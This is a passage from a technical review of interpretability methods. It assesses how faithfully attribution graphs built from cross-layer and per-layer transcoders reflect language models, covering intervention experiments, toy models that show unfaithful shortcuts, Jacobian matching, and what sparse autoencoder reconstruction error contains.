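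This is good evidence that influence identifies the pairs that matter, but the correlation includes pairs whose effects are nearly forced. Patching covered the source's layer and the next two, so only direct effects count for targets in those layers. A separate figure for more distant targets would be more informative. The three-layer range could also have lowered the correlation, because it leaves out whatever a CLT feature writes to later layers. The comparison also ignores signs, so a pair would still count as a success if the graph showed the source exciting a target that it actually inhibits.

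In their most demanding experiment, the researchers perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the models' internal states at every later layer. They froze attention in both models and perturbed one token position at a time. They tried random directions, the encoder directions of features, and changes to upstream features. They consider changes to upstream features the most realistic, because the model may hardly use the random directions, and the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder directions.

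One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together. If $c$ is the cosine and $r$ is the length of the predicted change relative to the true one, then

$$\text{normalised error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$ after one layer, the formula gives an error of 0.4. The predicted change has about the right size, so the error comes from its direction. If the cosine fell to 0.5 and the predicted change were three times as long as the actual change, the error would be 7, far worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change at all ($r = 0$).

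The 0.8 needs a reference point too, because the residual stream carries the perturbation to the next layer in both models even if their MLPs respond differently. As an invented example, suppose the comparison uses the residual stream, the perturbation has length 1, and the original layer adds a response of length 0.75 at right angles to it. A replacement model that didn't respond at all would then have a cosine of 0.8 and a normalised error of 0.36. A cosine of 0.8 after one layer can therefore occur even if the dictionary predicts nothing about the layer's response.

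Agreement fell sharply over more layers. Agreement on the direction of the change worsened gradually, but Ameisen and colleagues call the effect on its magnitude catastrophic. They suspect that frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a perturbation that enlarges the residual stream also enlarges the number that normalisation divides by, which damps the perturbation's effect on later layers. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the number from before the perturbation.

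Larger dictionaries predicted the directions of intervention effects slightly less accurately and their magnitudes clearly less accurately, despite lower reconstruction error and better graph scores. PLTs and CLTs had broadly similar cosines. The PLTs' normalised error was lower after one layer, but in the largest PLTs it accumulated slightly faster over several layers.

The decay matters even for short paths in a CLT graph, because their edges can skip many layers. A path with few edges may therefore depend on effects at distances where the two models no longer agree.

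### An acronym and a sum

The individual case studies went better than the decay would suggest. In the acronym case, the 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, each word activates features for saying its initial, and these feed features for saying "DA" and "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each group of features by −1 and measured the other groups.

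Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial, which was almost certain to happen because the effect is direct. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also suppressed the "say DA_" group. This is better evidence for the graph, in which that group depends on both initials.

Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" with a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the output. The researchers explain that "say _A" contains a single feature, compared with six in "say D_", and affects the output only indirectly. Suppressing "say _A" with a factor of −5 did have an effect. The explanation is plausible, but the edge weights should have been enough to estimate the effect of a factor of −1 in advance. Comparing that estimate with the result would have been a stricter test than strengthening the suppression until the output changed.

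For another prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two paths to "basketball", one from "sport" and one from "Michael Jordan". Suppressing the group of features on either path had a large effect on the output and a comparatively small effect on the other group. The small effect suggests that the intervention did not simply disrupt the model generally, which would probably have weakened both groups.

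The addition example has the most precise results. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph for this prompt has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. In the last-digit path, a feature group for numbers ending in 6 (_6) and another for numbers ending in 9 (_9) feed into a "lookup table" group for _6 + _9, which feeds into a group for sums ending in 5.

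Suppressing _6 weakened the whole last-digit path and left the estimates of size mostly intact. Suppressing the groups for the approximate size of the two numbers did the opposite. This is what the graph implies if the two kinds of path are separate.

With _6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, and with _9 suppressed, it answered 91. The first answer could be explained if the path added 9 to itself, which gives 18 and so a last digit of 8, while the other paths kept the tens digit at 9. But by the same reasoning, suppressing _9 should make the path add 6 to itself and give 92. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

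The failed prediction was more specific than the graph supports. The graph shows that the last digit depends on _6 and _9, but nothing in it implies that a reversed _6 would behave like a second 9. In both experiments the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, so the broad claim about separate paths held both times. The claim about doubling was correct in one of the two, and a wrong last digit chosen at random would match it one time in nine.

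### Steering strength, layers and groups

Successful interventions often had to be larger than the graph would suggest. If a group of features produces an effect, setting the group to zero should remove it. But Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original value to change the output meaningfully. When they added a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often set it far above its normal activation. They suspect the features do play the roles shown in the graph, but the experiments capture those roles only in part.

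Unexplained input could account for some of this. Suppose a downstream feature gets 10 units of input related to Texas, with 6 from "Texas" features and 4 from error nodes. Setting the features to zero leaves 4 units, and canceling those requires multiplying the features' original values by about −0.67. If the features supplied only 2 of the 10 units, the factor would have to be −4. A large factor may therefore mean that the dictionary misses most of the signal, but the same factor could be needed because the patching range leaves out part of the feature's effect or because other parts of the model compensate for the change.

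Strong steering can also push the model into states that never occur on ordinary text, where a feature may have effects that it doesn't have at its usual activation. *DifFRACT* uses factors from −15 to −80 in its main steering experiments on an image generator. Results at that strength show that a feature can change the picture, but they are weak evidence of how much it contributes without steering. A related problem is that the response to steering isn't linear. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) accounts for this in its graphs of steering effects by adding up each feature's contribution along the whole path from zero to full strength.

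Experimenters can also choose which layers to patch. Ameisen and colleagues typically try many patching ranges and keep the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable because a range that ends too early or too late can hide a real effect, but choosing the maximum also inflates the result. If each of 17 possible end layers gave only independent noise, the largest would on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above zero. Effects at neighbouring layers are similar, so the actual inflation should be smaller. Running the same search on features that are irrelevant according to the graph would measure it.

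Changing a whole group of features at once doesn't test each feature individually. If a group of six has the predicted effect, one feature may produce all of it and another may be mislabeled. For the most part, the researchers also check only whether the other groups and the output change in the expected direction.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge all this and call their validation very coarse. They defend the coarse mechanisms on the grounds that, in the case studies, features typically had the effects that the graph implied, both on other features and on the output. That is a fair defence of a claim such as "the last digit and the size of the sum take separate paths", but not of claims about individual edge weights or the share of an effect that travels along one path rather than another. They say that a graph would ideally let them predict the effect of any feature at any layer on any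 other feature, and that their predictions are much worse many layers away than nearby.

A more specific prediction is sometimes possible. In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the tokens that a feature promotes most strongly are almost all versions of "green". Its downstream connections mostly concern the colour's hexadecimal code, which suggested testing it on the question "What is the hex value of green?" Steering the feature negatively changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The feature's relevance to this question could be predicted from its connections but not from its promoted tokens. This single example is little evidence of how often such predictions succeed.

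### Comparing labelled features with random ones

An intervention is more convincing if similar interventions on other features fail. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, included this comparison in a test of feature labels. They used a public CLT for Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. Their program measures how active each feature in a graph is on a few related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and assigns it a role and a name based on the tokens where it is most active. Features with the same role and name form a group.

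For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the program put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. With ungrouped features counted as unexplained, completeness was 0.83 and the replacement score was 0.53. A hand-annotated version on Neuronpedia kept only 21 features in five groups, and its completeness was 0.70 and its replacement score 0.30.

Birardi and Paulo then tried to swap one answer for another. They suppressed the groups for the original city, state and capital, and amplified the corresponding groups from another state's graph. A swap counted as a hit if the text that the model went on to generate contained the first token of the new answer. They ran the same kind of test on book characters and authors, products and company founders, and paintings and painters. (The paper counts 44,596 interventions. The conference listing by Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated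 Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives 45,596.)

They compared the labelled groups with two controls. The random control used the same number of features at each layer, drawn from outside the relevant groups. The influence control took the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, until their combined influence matched that of the labelled groups. For all three methods, they searched for the best steering strength. The table gives the percentage of swaps that succeeded.

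| Domain | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The comparison slightly favours the labelled groups, because the labelled result for each pair is the best of seven combinations of groups, while the random result is the best of three draws. Seven independent draws at the same success rate would raise the random result to about 1.6% for state capitals and 17% for products, still far below the labelled results.

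The comparison also shows why suppression is weak evidence. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they didn't steer the model toward any particular new answer. A drop in the probability of the correct answer, which many inhibition experiments report, may therefore mean only that the intervention disrupted the model. Disruption alone is much less likely to produce a specific new answer.

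These experiments let attention change, so the swaps had to work under conditions that the graph doesn't describe. Birardi and Paulo consider this stronger evidence than patching with frozen attention, and think the changes in attention may also explain some of the misses. But their method adds scaled decoder vectors to the residual stream at the downstream layers, which Ameisen and colleagues avoid because of double-counting, so its steering strengths aren't comparable with those from constrained patching. Steering worked best on the feature groups for the answer and for the intermediate step, such as the state, but amplifying an output feature such as "say Austin" makes its token more likely almost automatically. Swaps that change only the state are a better test, because the model still has to get from the state to its capital.

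The Dallas graph also allows a rare comparison between graph scores and intervention results. Swaps from the other 49 states succeeded 38 times with the human-made groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin as the target, and 40 times with the program's groups, although the program's graph had a much higher replacement score (0.53 compared with 0.30). Swaps using random features never succeeded, and swaps using influential features succeeded at most 6 times. A few well-chosen features were enough to redirect the answer, so a successful swap doesn't show that the groups cover most of the computation.

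Controls can also differ in how strongly they perturb the model. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of vision models, steering the features with the highest attribution scores changed the target by 7.70 on average, about 33 times the 0.23 for random active features. But the top features also received larger interventions. Relative to the size of the intervention, the changes were 1.94% and 0.20%, a ratio of about 10. The attribution scores still identified the more effective features, but much of the raw gap came from the larger interventions.

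A control can show what a graph adds over simpler ways of finding features. *DifFRACT* tested the image generator FLUX.1, which tends to draw a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed a "red" feature along with three companion features chosen by different methods. Suppressing companions from the attribution graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% for companions that tended to be active at the same time as the "red" feature. This difference wasn't statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's companions destroyed the object less often (13.8% compared with 21.7%). Most of the success in changing the colour therefore didn't require a graph, but the graph helped to find features with fewer side effects.

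### Ablations in an image generator

*DifFRACT* also repeated the test of feature pairs on FLUX.1, under stricter conditions than those for the 18-layer model. It used 86 attribution graphs, each explaining one target feature. In each graph, the researchers took the 30 feature nodes with the most influence on the others and removed them one at a time from the original network. To remove a feature, they subtracted its activation times its decoder vector from the true MLP output at a single position, and let everything else run normally, including attention. They then compared the size of the changes in the other 29 features' pre-activations with the graph's influence values. Because these were PLT features, which each write to one layer, there was no double-counting and no patching range to choose.

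Thirty features make 870 ordered pairs, but influence in a graph only runs forward, so at most 435 of those pairs can have a nonzero influence. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.68 for graphs with a target in the image stream and 0.55 for graphs with a target in the text stream, and individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The image-stream average is close to the 0.72 for the 18-layer model, even though attention could change. The tests also differ in other ways, so the similar correlations don't show that the two methods are equally faithful.

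The 86 targets came from the study's own case studies and aren't an independent sample. But within each graph, the researchers used every pair among the top 30, so they couldn't select the ones that worked. The comparison also mixes units, because influence is a share of the target's input, while the measured effect is an absolute change in its pre-activation. That change tends to be larger for features with larger inputs, which adds scatter unrelated to whether the graph is right.

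The difference between the two streams shows that a smaller unexplained share doesn't necessarily mean more accurate predictions. In the pruned graphs with text targets, error nodes supplied on average 3.5% of what the graph had to explain about the target's pre-activation, compared with 30% for image targets. (These errors include features that the program didn't trace further.) Yet the text graphs had a lower Spearman correlation, and their average Pearson correlation, which gives more weight to the largest effects, was about the same (0.74 compared with 0.77). *DifFRACT* attributes the lower Spearman figure to pairs with low or middling influence, whose actual effects varied by a factor of ten or more at the same predicted value. The strongest connections in the text graphs were about as reliable as those in the image graphs, but the weaker ones weren't trustworthy, even though the graphs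 covered nearly all of the target's input.

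## Models with a known mechanism: accurate reconstruction by the wrong route

Even a dictionary with no reconstruction error may work by a different mechanism than the original model. This is hard to prove for a language model because nobody knows its true mechanism well enough to compare. Researchers therefore build small models by hand, train a dictionary on them and check whether it recovers the mechanism they put in.

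### Two steps become one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The model has two MLP layers joined by a residual stream, with no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

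ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1, and for any other pair it is 0. So e + f equals 1 exactly when a and b differ, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which is 1 only if both pairs differ:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

All nine values have their own directions in the stream, so there is no superposition to untangle.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and trained PLTs for comparison. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The PLTs recovered the two steps, with second-layer features that read only e, f, g and h and activated only when the answer was true. The CLT, under enough sparsity pressure, never activated a second-layer feature. It used about two first-layer features on an average input, and their decoder vectors for the second layer wrote the answer directly.

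Only eight of the CLT's features ever activate, and together they form a lookup table. Four each detect one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and write the intermediate values and the answer together. The other four detect that a pair matches and cancel the intermediate values for that pair.

A graph built from this CLT would run from the inputs to first-layer features and from there to the answer. It would not show that the second layer reads e, f, g and h. Its completeness and replacement scores would both be 1, and the CLT would also pass a full swap on all 16 inputs. Intervening between the layers would expose the problem. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1, so the original model's answer is 1. Erasing e from the stream before the second layer changes that answer to 0, but the CLT's answer stays at 1 because none of its active features reads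 e.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

A wide, shallow network can often imitate a deep one. PLTs have little room to do this because they must predict each layer's output from that layer's own input. Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that predicting one step at a time greatly limits how far a transcoder's mechanism can diverge from the model's. A CLT loosens that limit because an early feature can write to a later layer's output without using anything computed in between.

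Writing to more layers also adds little to a feature's sparsity penalty. The usual penalty depends on the length of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors, which grows only with the square root of the number of layers. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, and its activation times the constant $c$ is 1. The concatenated vector has length 2, so the penalty is $\lambda \tanh(2) \approx 0.96\lambda$. Four separate features that each write to one layer would have a total penalty of $4\lambda \tanh(1) \approx 3.05\lambda$. A TopK dictionary limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't penalize the extra decoder vectors at all.

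Training can favor the shallow version even when it needs far more features than the real structure, because the penalty applies only to active features. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the hand-built design needs 21 neurons, while a lookup table needs an entry for each of the 1,024 combinations that make the expression true. But any one input activates only one of those entries, whereas the faithful version would have 11 features active. The shortcut is therefore limited mainly by the size of the dictionary. That limit matters for real models, whose possible inputs vastly outnumber any dictionary's features, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible there. The shortcut could still occur on text common enough to warrant its own features.

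### Merging or skipping

CLTs are meant to combine layers. Collapsing the seven-step Copenhagen chain into layer 1 makes the graph easier to read and loses little if each feature only strengthens the one before. But in the PLT graph, Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which starts mutual reinforcement that the CLT graph can't show. Omitting this reinforcement is a mistake only if it also happens in the original model, and they don't determine whether it does.

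Lange and colleagues propose a way to tell the two cases apart. If a layer writes in a direction largely orthogonal to the output of the later layer that reads it, the first layer has computed a separate intermediate result and the graph should show it. By this rule, a step from one Copenhagen feature to the next is probably repetition, and a step from Copenhagen to Denmark probably isn't. They also suggest a causal test that blocks the later layer from reading the earlier layer's output. If the layers were contributing to one feature side by side, the behaviour should persist. But the test would be hard to interpret for an amplification chain, because an amplifier depends on its input even when it adds no new concept.

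The replacement score rises in both cases. Suppose each step back from the output has a 90% chance of avoiding error. A faithful graph of the Boolean model takes three steps to reach the inputs and scores $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. The CLT's graph takes two and scores 0.81, only because it omits a step the model performs. Most of the CLT's lead over PLTs on the telephone prompt also came from shorter paths, and the scores don't distinguish merged repetition from skipped computation. So a higher replacement score can't show that a CLT describes the model more faithfully than PLTs do. Comparisons between two CLTs are safer, though a larger CLT can also hold more lookup features.

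### Signs of the shortcut in language models

Lange and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models and describe their evidence as preliminary. They trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 features per layer, 100 million tokens of text and about 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas in PLTs trained jointly in the same way, the number was similar across layers.

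This pattern follows from the incentive argument, but accurate merging would produce it too, because a CLT that represents a repeated feature only once will tend to place it in the layer where it first appears. The pattern also isn't universal. In the CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base, active features were concentrated in the middle layers, although the last layer had very few.

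The second experiment used Gemma 2 2B and public dictionaries. For each prompt, the researchers added up the positive edges in the graph by the layer of the source feature. They describe 60 prompts in the text but 45 in a figure caption. With the PLTs, the total grew roughly in proportion to depth. With the CLT, almost all of it came from layers 0 and 1. The two sets of dictionaries came from different developers, so training choices other than cross-layer decoders may explain some of this difference.

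Their most detailed case is the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma predicts "sell". The PLT graph has one group of late features that promotes forms of "sell" and another, active on lists of present-tense verbs, that promotes such verbs. This suggests that much of the prediction comes from general grammar, with memory of the licence correcting the result. The CLT graph also has a "say sell" feature, but it connects mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that detect particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features there, so a reader of that graph would conclude that the model simply recites the licence.

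To check that the verb features were not just an artefact of this prompt, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 controls. The features activated where expected in 11 of the 20 verb prompts and in none of the controls. Multiplying the features by −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling", and steering had a similar effect on a licence they had made up.

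The activation test is better evidence than the steering test. The steered features are in layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model and directly promote present-tense verbs, so the steering result was nearly guaranteed. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT could be right here, in which case the intermediate step in the PLTs would be an artifact.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* offers indirect support from the models' own neurons. For two public CLTs, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it measured what share of each feature's squared decoder length goes to later layers and how closely the feature's encoder matches the nearest neuron. The two measures were negatively correlated in every layer shown, with coefficients from −0.59 to −0.93. Features that matched no neuron typically sent over 80% of their output to later layers. The study interprets this as a sign that cross-layer connections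 are unfaithful, but draws no firm conclusion about CLTs. A feature that correctly merges the work of many neurons across several layers would also fail to match any single neuron.

### The objections

When the work appeared online, one reader said that the toy model would be more convincing if it included inputs on which the CLT gives a different answer from the original. Training used only inputs of ±1, but the model also accepts other numbers. A hand-made lookup table shows what could happen. Give it four features of the form

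$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\pm(a-b) \pm (c-d) - 3\right)$$

one for each choice of signs, and add them up. The sum matches the original's answer on all 16 training inputs. On the input (1.5, −1, 1, 1), the original computes e = 1.5 and answers 0.5, while the table answers 0. The trained CLT has different weights, so its failures may be elsewhere, but a perfect score on the training inputs clearly doesn't determine the answer on others.

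Lange agreed that the test was interesting and suggested that it might be related to his group's unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorised sequences. If a CLT behaves like a lookup table, memorised text should be the easiest case, so this failure counts somewhat against the simplest version of the theory. He didn't accept that faithfulness means only generalising correctly. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and their answers would always match. The reader replied that he cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. That position is reasonable for someone who uses graphs to predict behaviour, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model actually performed an intermediate calculation.

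Another reader thought that a faithful one-layer CLT must exist for this task, because a single MLP can compute the whole expression. The reader also suggested that the CLT in the licence example might just be missing one feature. Lange answered that a one-layer account can't be faithful to a two-step circuit, however well it reconstructs the outputs. He said the missing feature was the point, because the loss function encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers. The toy model supports that answer only for toy models, and the single licence example can't show how often CLTs miss such features in Gemma. Lange said the group was working on more cases.

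The group's preferred remedy is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the joined vector, so that writing to four layers counts four times as much as writing to one. They hadn't tried it, but a third reader had in CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers, possibly because of the tanh in the penalty. In the four-layer example above, the change raises the input to tanh from 2 to 4, but the penalty rises only from 0.96λ to just under λ, still a third of the penalty for four separate features. Applying tanh to each layer's decoder before adding would remove this difference. A simpler option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, say five. This would prevent the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, but it would still allow the toy model's shortcut, which spans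 only two layers.

### A transcoder that memorises

PLTs can also be unfaithful, as Olah shows with an even simpler model. The model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Each output needs two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds almost exactly these features.

Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature for that input alone, which produces all three outputs at once. The original model treats the input like any other, so this feature represents memorisation by the transcoder. It arises because the sparsity penalty favours one active feature over three. In Olah's tests, the extent of memorisation depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty. Real training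 text contains many repeated passages, such as licences, so a feature that recognises one could reflect the language model's own mechanism or memorisation by the transcoder.

The difference shows up in the derivatives. Suppose the memorising feature adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ to each of the first three outputs and no other feature is active. On the repeated input, the transcoder correctly returns 1, 1, 1. Increasing $x_1$ by 0.1 raises only the first output in the original model, but all three in the transcoder. The transcoder's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input, is therefore wrong even though the reconstruction error is zero.

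Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians. Computing them in full would be very expensive for a large model, but a random vector $v$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 gives the same penalty on average:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v \left\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \right\rVert^2$$

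Jacobian matching largely solved the problem in the toy model. The memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the three affected positions remained slightly rotated. A transcoder could match the Jacobian artificially by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have large derivatives. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If one concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, the true Jacobian will include small effects from those other concepts, which a clean explanation should leave out. He presents all of this with low confidence, comparing it to a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

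The same penalty should in principle catch the Boolean shortcut. When the expression is true, the second layer's output changes one for one with e, while the CLT's version of that output doesn't depend on the second layer's input. Olah tested only a single layer, so this remains a prediction.

### Derivatives in full-size models

Jacobian measurements suggest that the problem also occurs outside toy models. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobian of a public transcoder and that of the MLP. Features that closely match a single neuron accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. Many of those features also depend on the random weights that training starts from. The paper compared two transcoders with a million features each, trained on this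 layer and differing only in their starting weights, and only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, found that transcoders' Jacobians on the 18-layer model seemed to get worse as the dictionaries grew. Part of the cause is structural. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, and the real MLP responds to many more. Their alternative, called a MOLT, replaces features with small matrices that switch on and off:

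$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function, and $U_tV_t$ is a matrix of limited rank that transforms the input when its condition is met. Because each matrix can respond to dozens or hundreds of directions, a few active matrices can approximate the MLP much more closely. MOLTs had substantially higher Jacobian similarity than transcoders with the same number of active units, and the similarity varied less with size. If Olah is right about small effects from shared neurons, some of that increase in similarity could come from matching details that don't need explaining.

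MOLTs also make graphs harder to read. A transform has no fixed direction to label, so researchers have to combine it with SAE features and record which transforms carried each edge. Many edges passed through transforms that select for words such as "is" or "Assistant" and have no clear meaning. These Jacobian comparisons also cover one layer at a time, so they can't detect a CLT feature that skips a step between layers.

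## Studies of the error itself: noise, missing features or unfinished computation

A dictionary can describe the wrong mechanism even when it has no reconstruction error. Dictionaries for real language models do leave an error, and whether a reader can safely ignore it depends on what it contains. Noise with no effect on later layers would be harmless, but a concept that the model used to reach its answer would be a missing step in the graph. Most research on the question has studied SAEs rather than transcoders, and it considers four kinds of content:

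- missing features, which are too rare for this dictionary to have learned but which a larger one would learn;
- dense structure, meaning parts of the activation that aren't a sum of a few directions;
- introduced error, which comes from the dictionary itself, for example when it makes a feature too strong;
- unfinished features, which the model builds up over several layers and which an early layer's dictionary doesn't recognise.

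Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the error as a sum of missing features, dense structure and introduced error. Suppose an activation consists of features with directions $u_i$ and strengths $w_i$, plus a dense part $D$. The SAE learns only the $m$ most common features, and estimates their directions and strengths imperfectly. Then

$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\, u_i}_{\text{missing}} + \underbrace{D}_{\text{dense}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le m}\left(w_i\, u_i - \hat{w}_i\, \hat{u}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced}}$$

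The printed version reverses the sign of the last term, which doesn't affect the argument. In this model, a larger dictionary shrinks the term for missing features and leaves the other two about the same. The model has no separate term for unfinished features, which at any single layer would look like missing features or dense structure.

### Is the error worse than noise?

Gurnee (2024) compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size, using 2 million tokens of text and SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. Working on one layer at a time, he replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. He then repeated this with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. The SAE reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did.

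The gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one token, so it wasn't caused by errors adding up across the prompt. Its size also varied widely. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as the average of 500 random points at the same position, while others did far more. The best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap at other layers, which suggests that some tokens are hard for SAEs to reconstruct throughout the model.

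A random direction is a lenient comparison, however. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and if later layers responded strongly to only 77 of them, a random error would have only about a tenth of its squared length in those dimensions. Follow-up studies by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim used a more realistic baseline, which moved the activation along the difference between two real activations. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared with this baseline. SAE errors are therefore about as harmful as real differences between activations of the same size, so it would be a mistake to treat them as harmless noise.

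### How much of the error is predictable

If missing features occupy directions that the learned features don't use, a linear map could recover them from the activation by picking out those directions. A linear map should do worse on introduced error, because that comes from the encoder's nonlinear decisions about which features to activate. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted the best linear map $B$ from activation to error and split the error in two:

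$$e(x) = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{r(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

They applied this to public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fit the map on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations on text from the Pile and tested it on the rest. Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70–95% of its variance.

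The linear map predicted a smaller share of the error in larger dictionaries, but their total error was also smaller. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error, the part the map could not predict, therefore stayed roughly constant in the middle layers (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of the 9B model) as long as the number of active features was fixed. As an invented example, suppose a small dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and the map predicts half of that, leaving 15%. If a larger dictionary leaves 20% unexplained and the map predicts a quarter of that, 15% still remains. At other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though there were fewer SAEs to compare.

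They also found that the tokens larger SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones smaller SAEs do. If the trend in the middle layers continued, no increase in dictionary size alone would remove the nonlinear error there. Allowing more active features might remove it, but the explanation would be denser.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error. To check their method, they treated SAE reconstructions as real activations, so they knew every feature in them. They hid some features from the SAE, then added random noise to its input to imitate dense structure or to its output to imitate introduced error. Their estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added. But the method didn't work on sums of random vectors, so it depends on how the features are arranged. Real introduced error is also unlikely to be random noise.

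The nonlinear part of SAE error can also contain ordinary features that a larger dictionary might learn, because features can share directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares decoders on a toy example in which two sparse features share a single dimension. A nonlinear decoder can recover both almost perfectly, but any linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. If an SAE learned one of these features and missed the other, at least half of the missing feature's variance would count as nonlinear error.

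The two parts of the error differed slightly in practice. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. This is consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer missing features, but does not show that it contains none.

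Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction recovered roughly as much of the lost performance as its size would suggest. A graph may include the right concepts at the wrong strengths if an error node mainly corrects mistakes in the dictionary's features, but it lacks some concepts altogether if the node mainly carries missing features.

The researchers also tried to reduce the nonlinear error by keeping the SAE's feature directions but replacing its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features. This lowered the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so poor choices by the encoder can't explain much of it, though inaccurate feature directions still could. They also tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it. Each component's reconstruction predicted 6–10%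 of the total error and 4–14% of the nonlinear part. Circuit analysis could therefore trace a little of the error to earlier features, but most would stay unexplained.

### A small error that isn't small

The reported size of the error also depends on what it is divided by. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models, most of which have a few extremely large values in the residual stream. These values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well scores very well even if it reconstructs everything else poorly.

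Let $w_1$ be the share of variance along that direction. When the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

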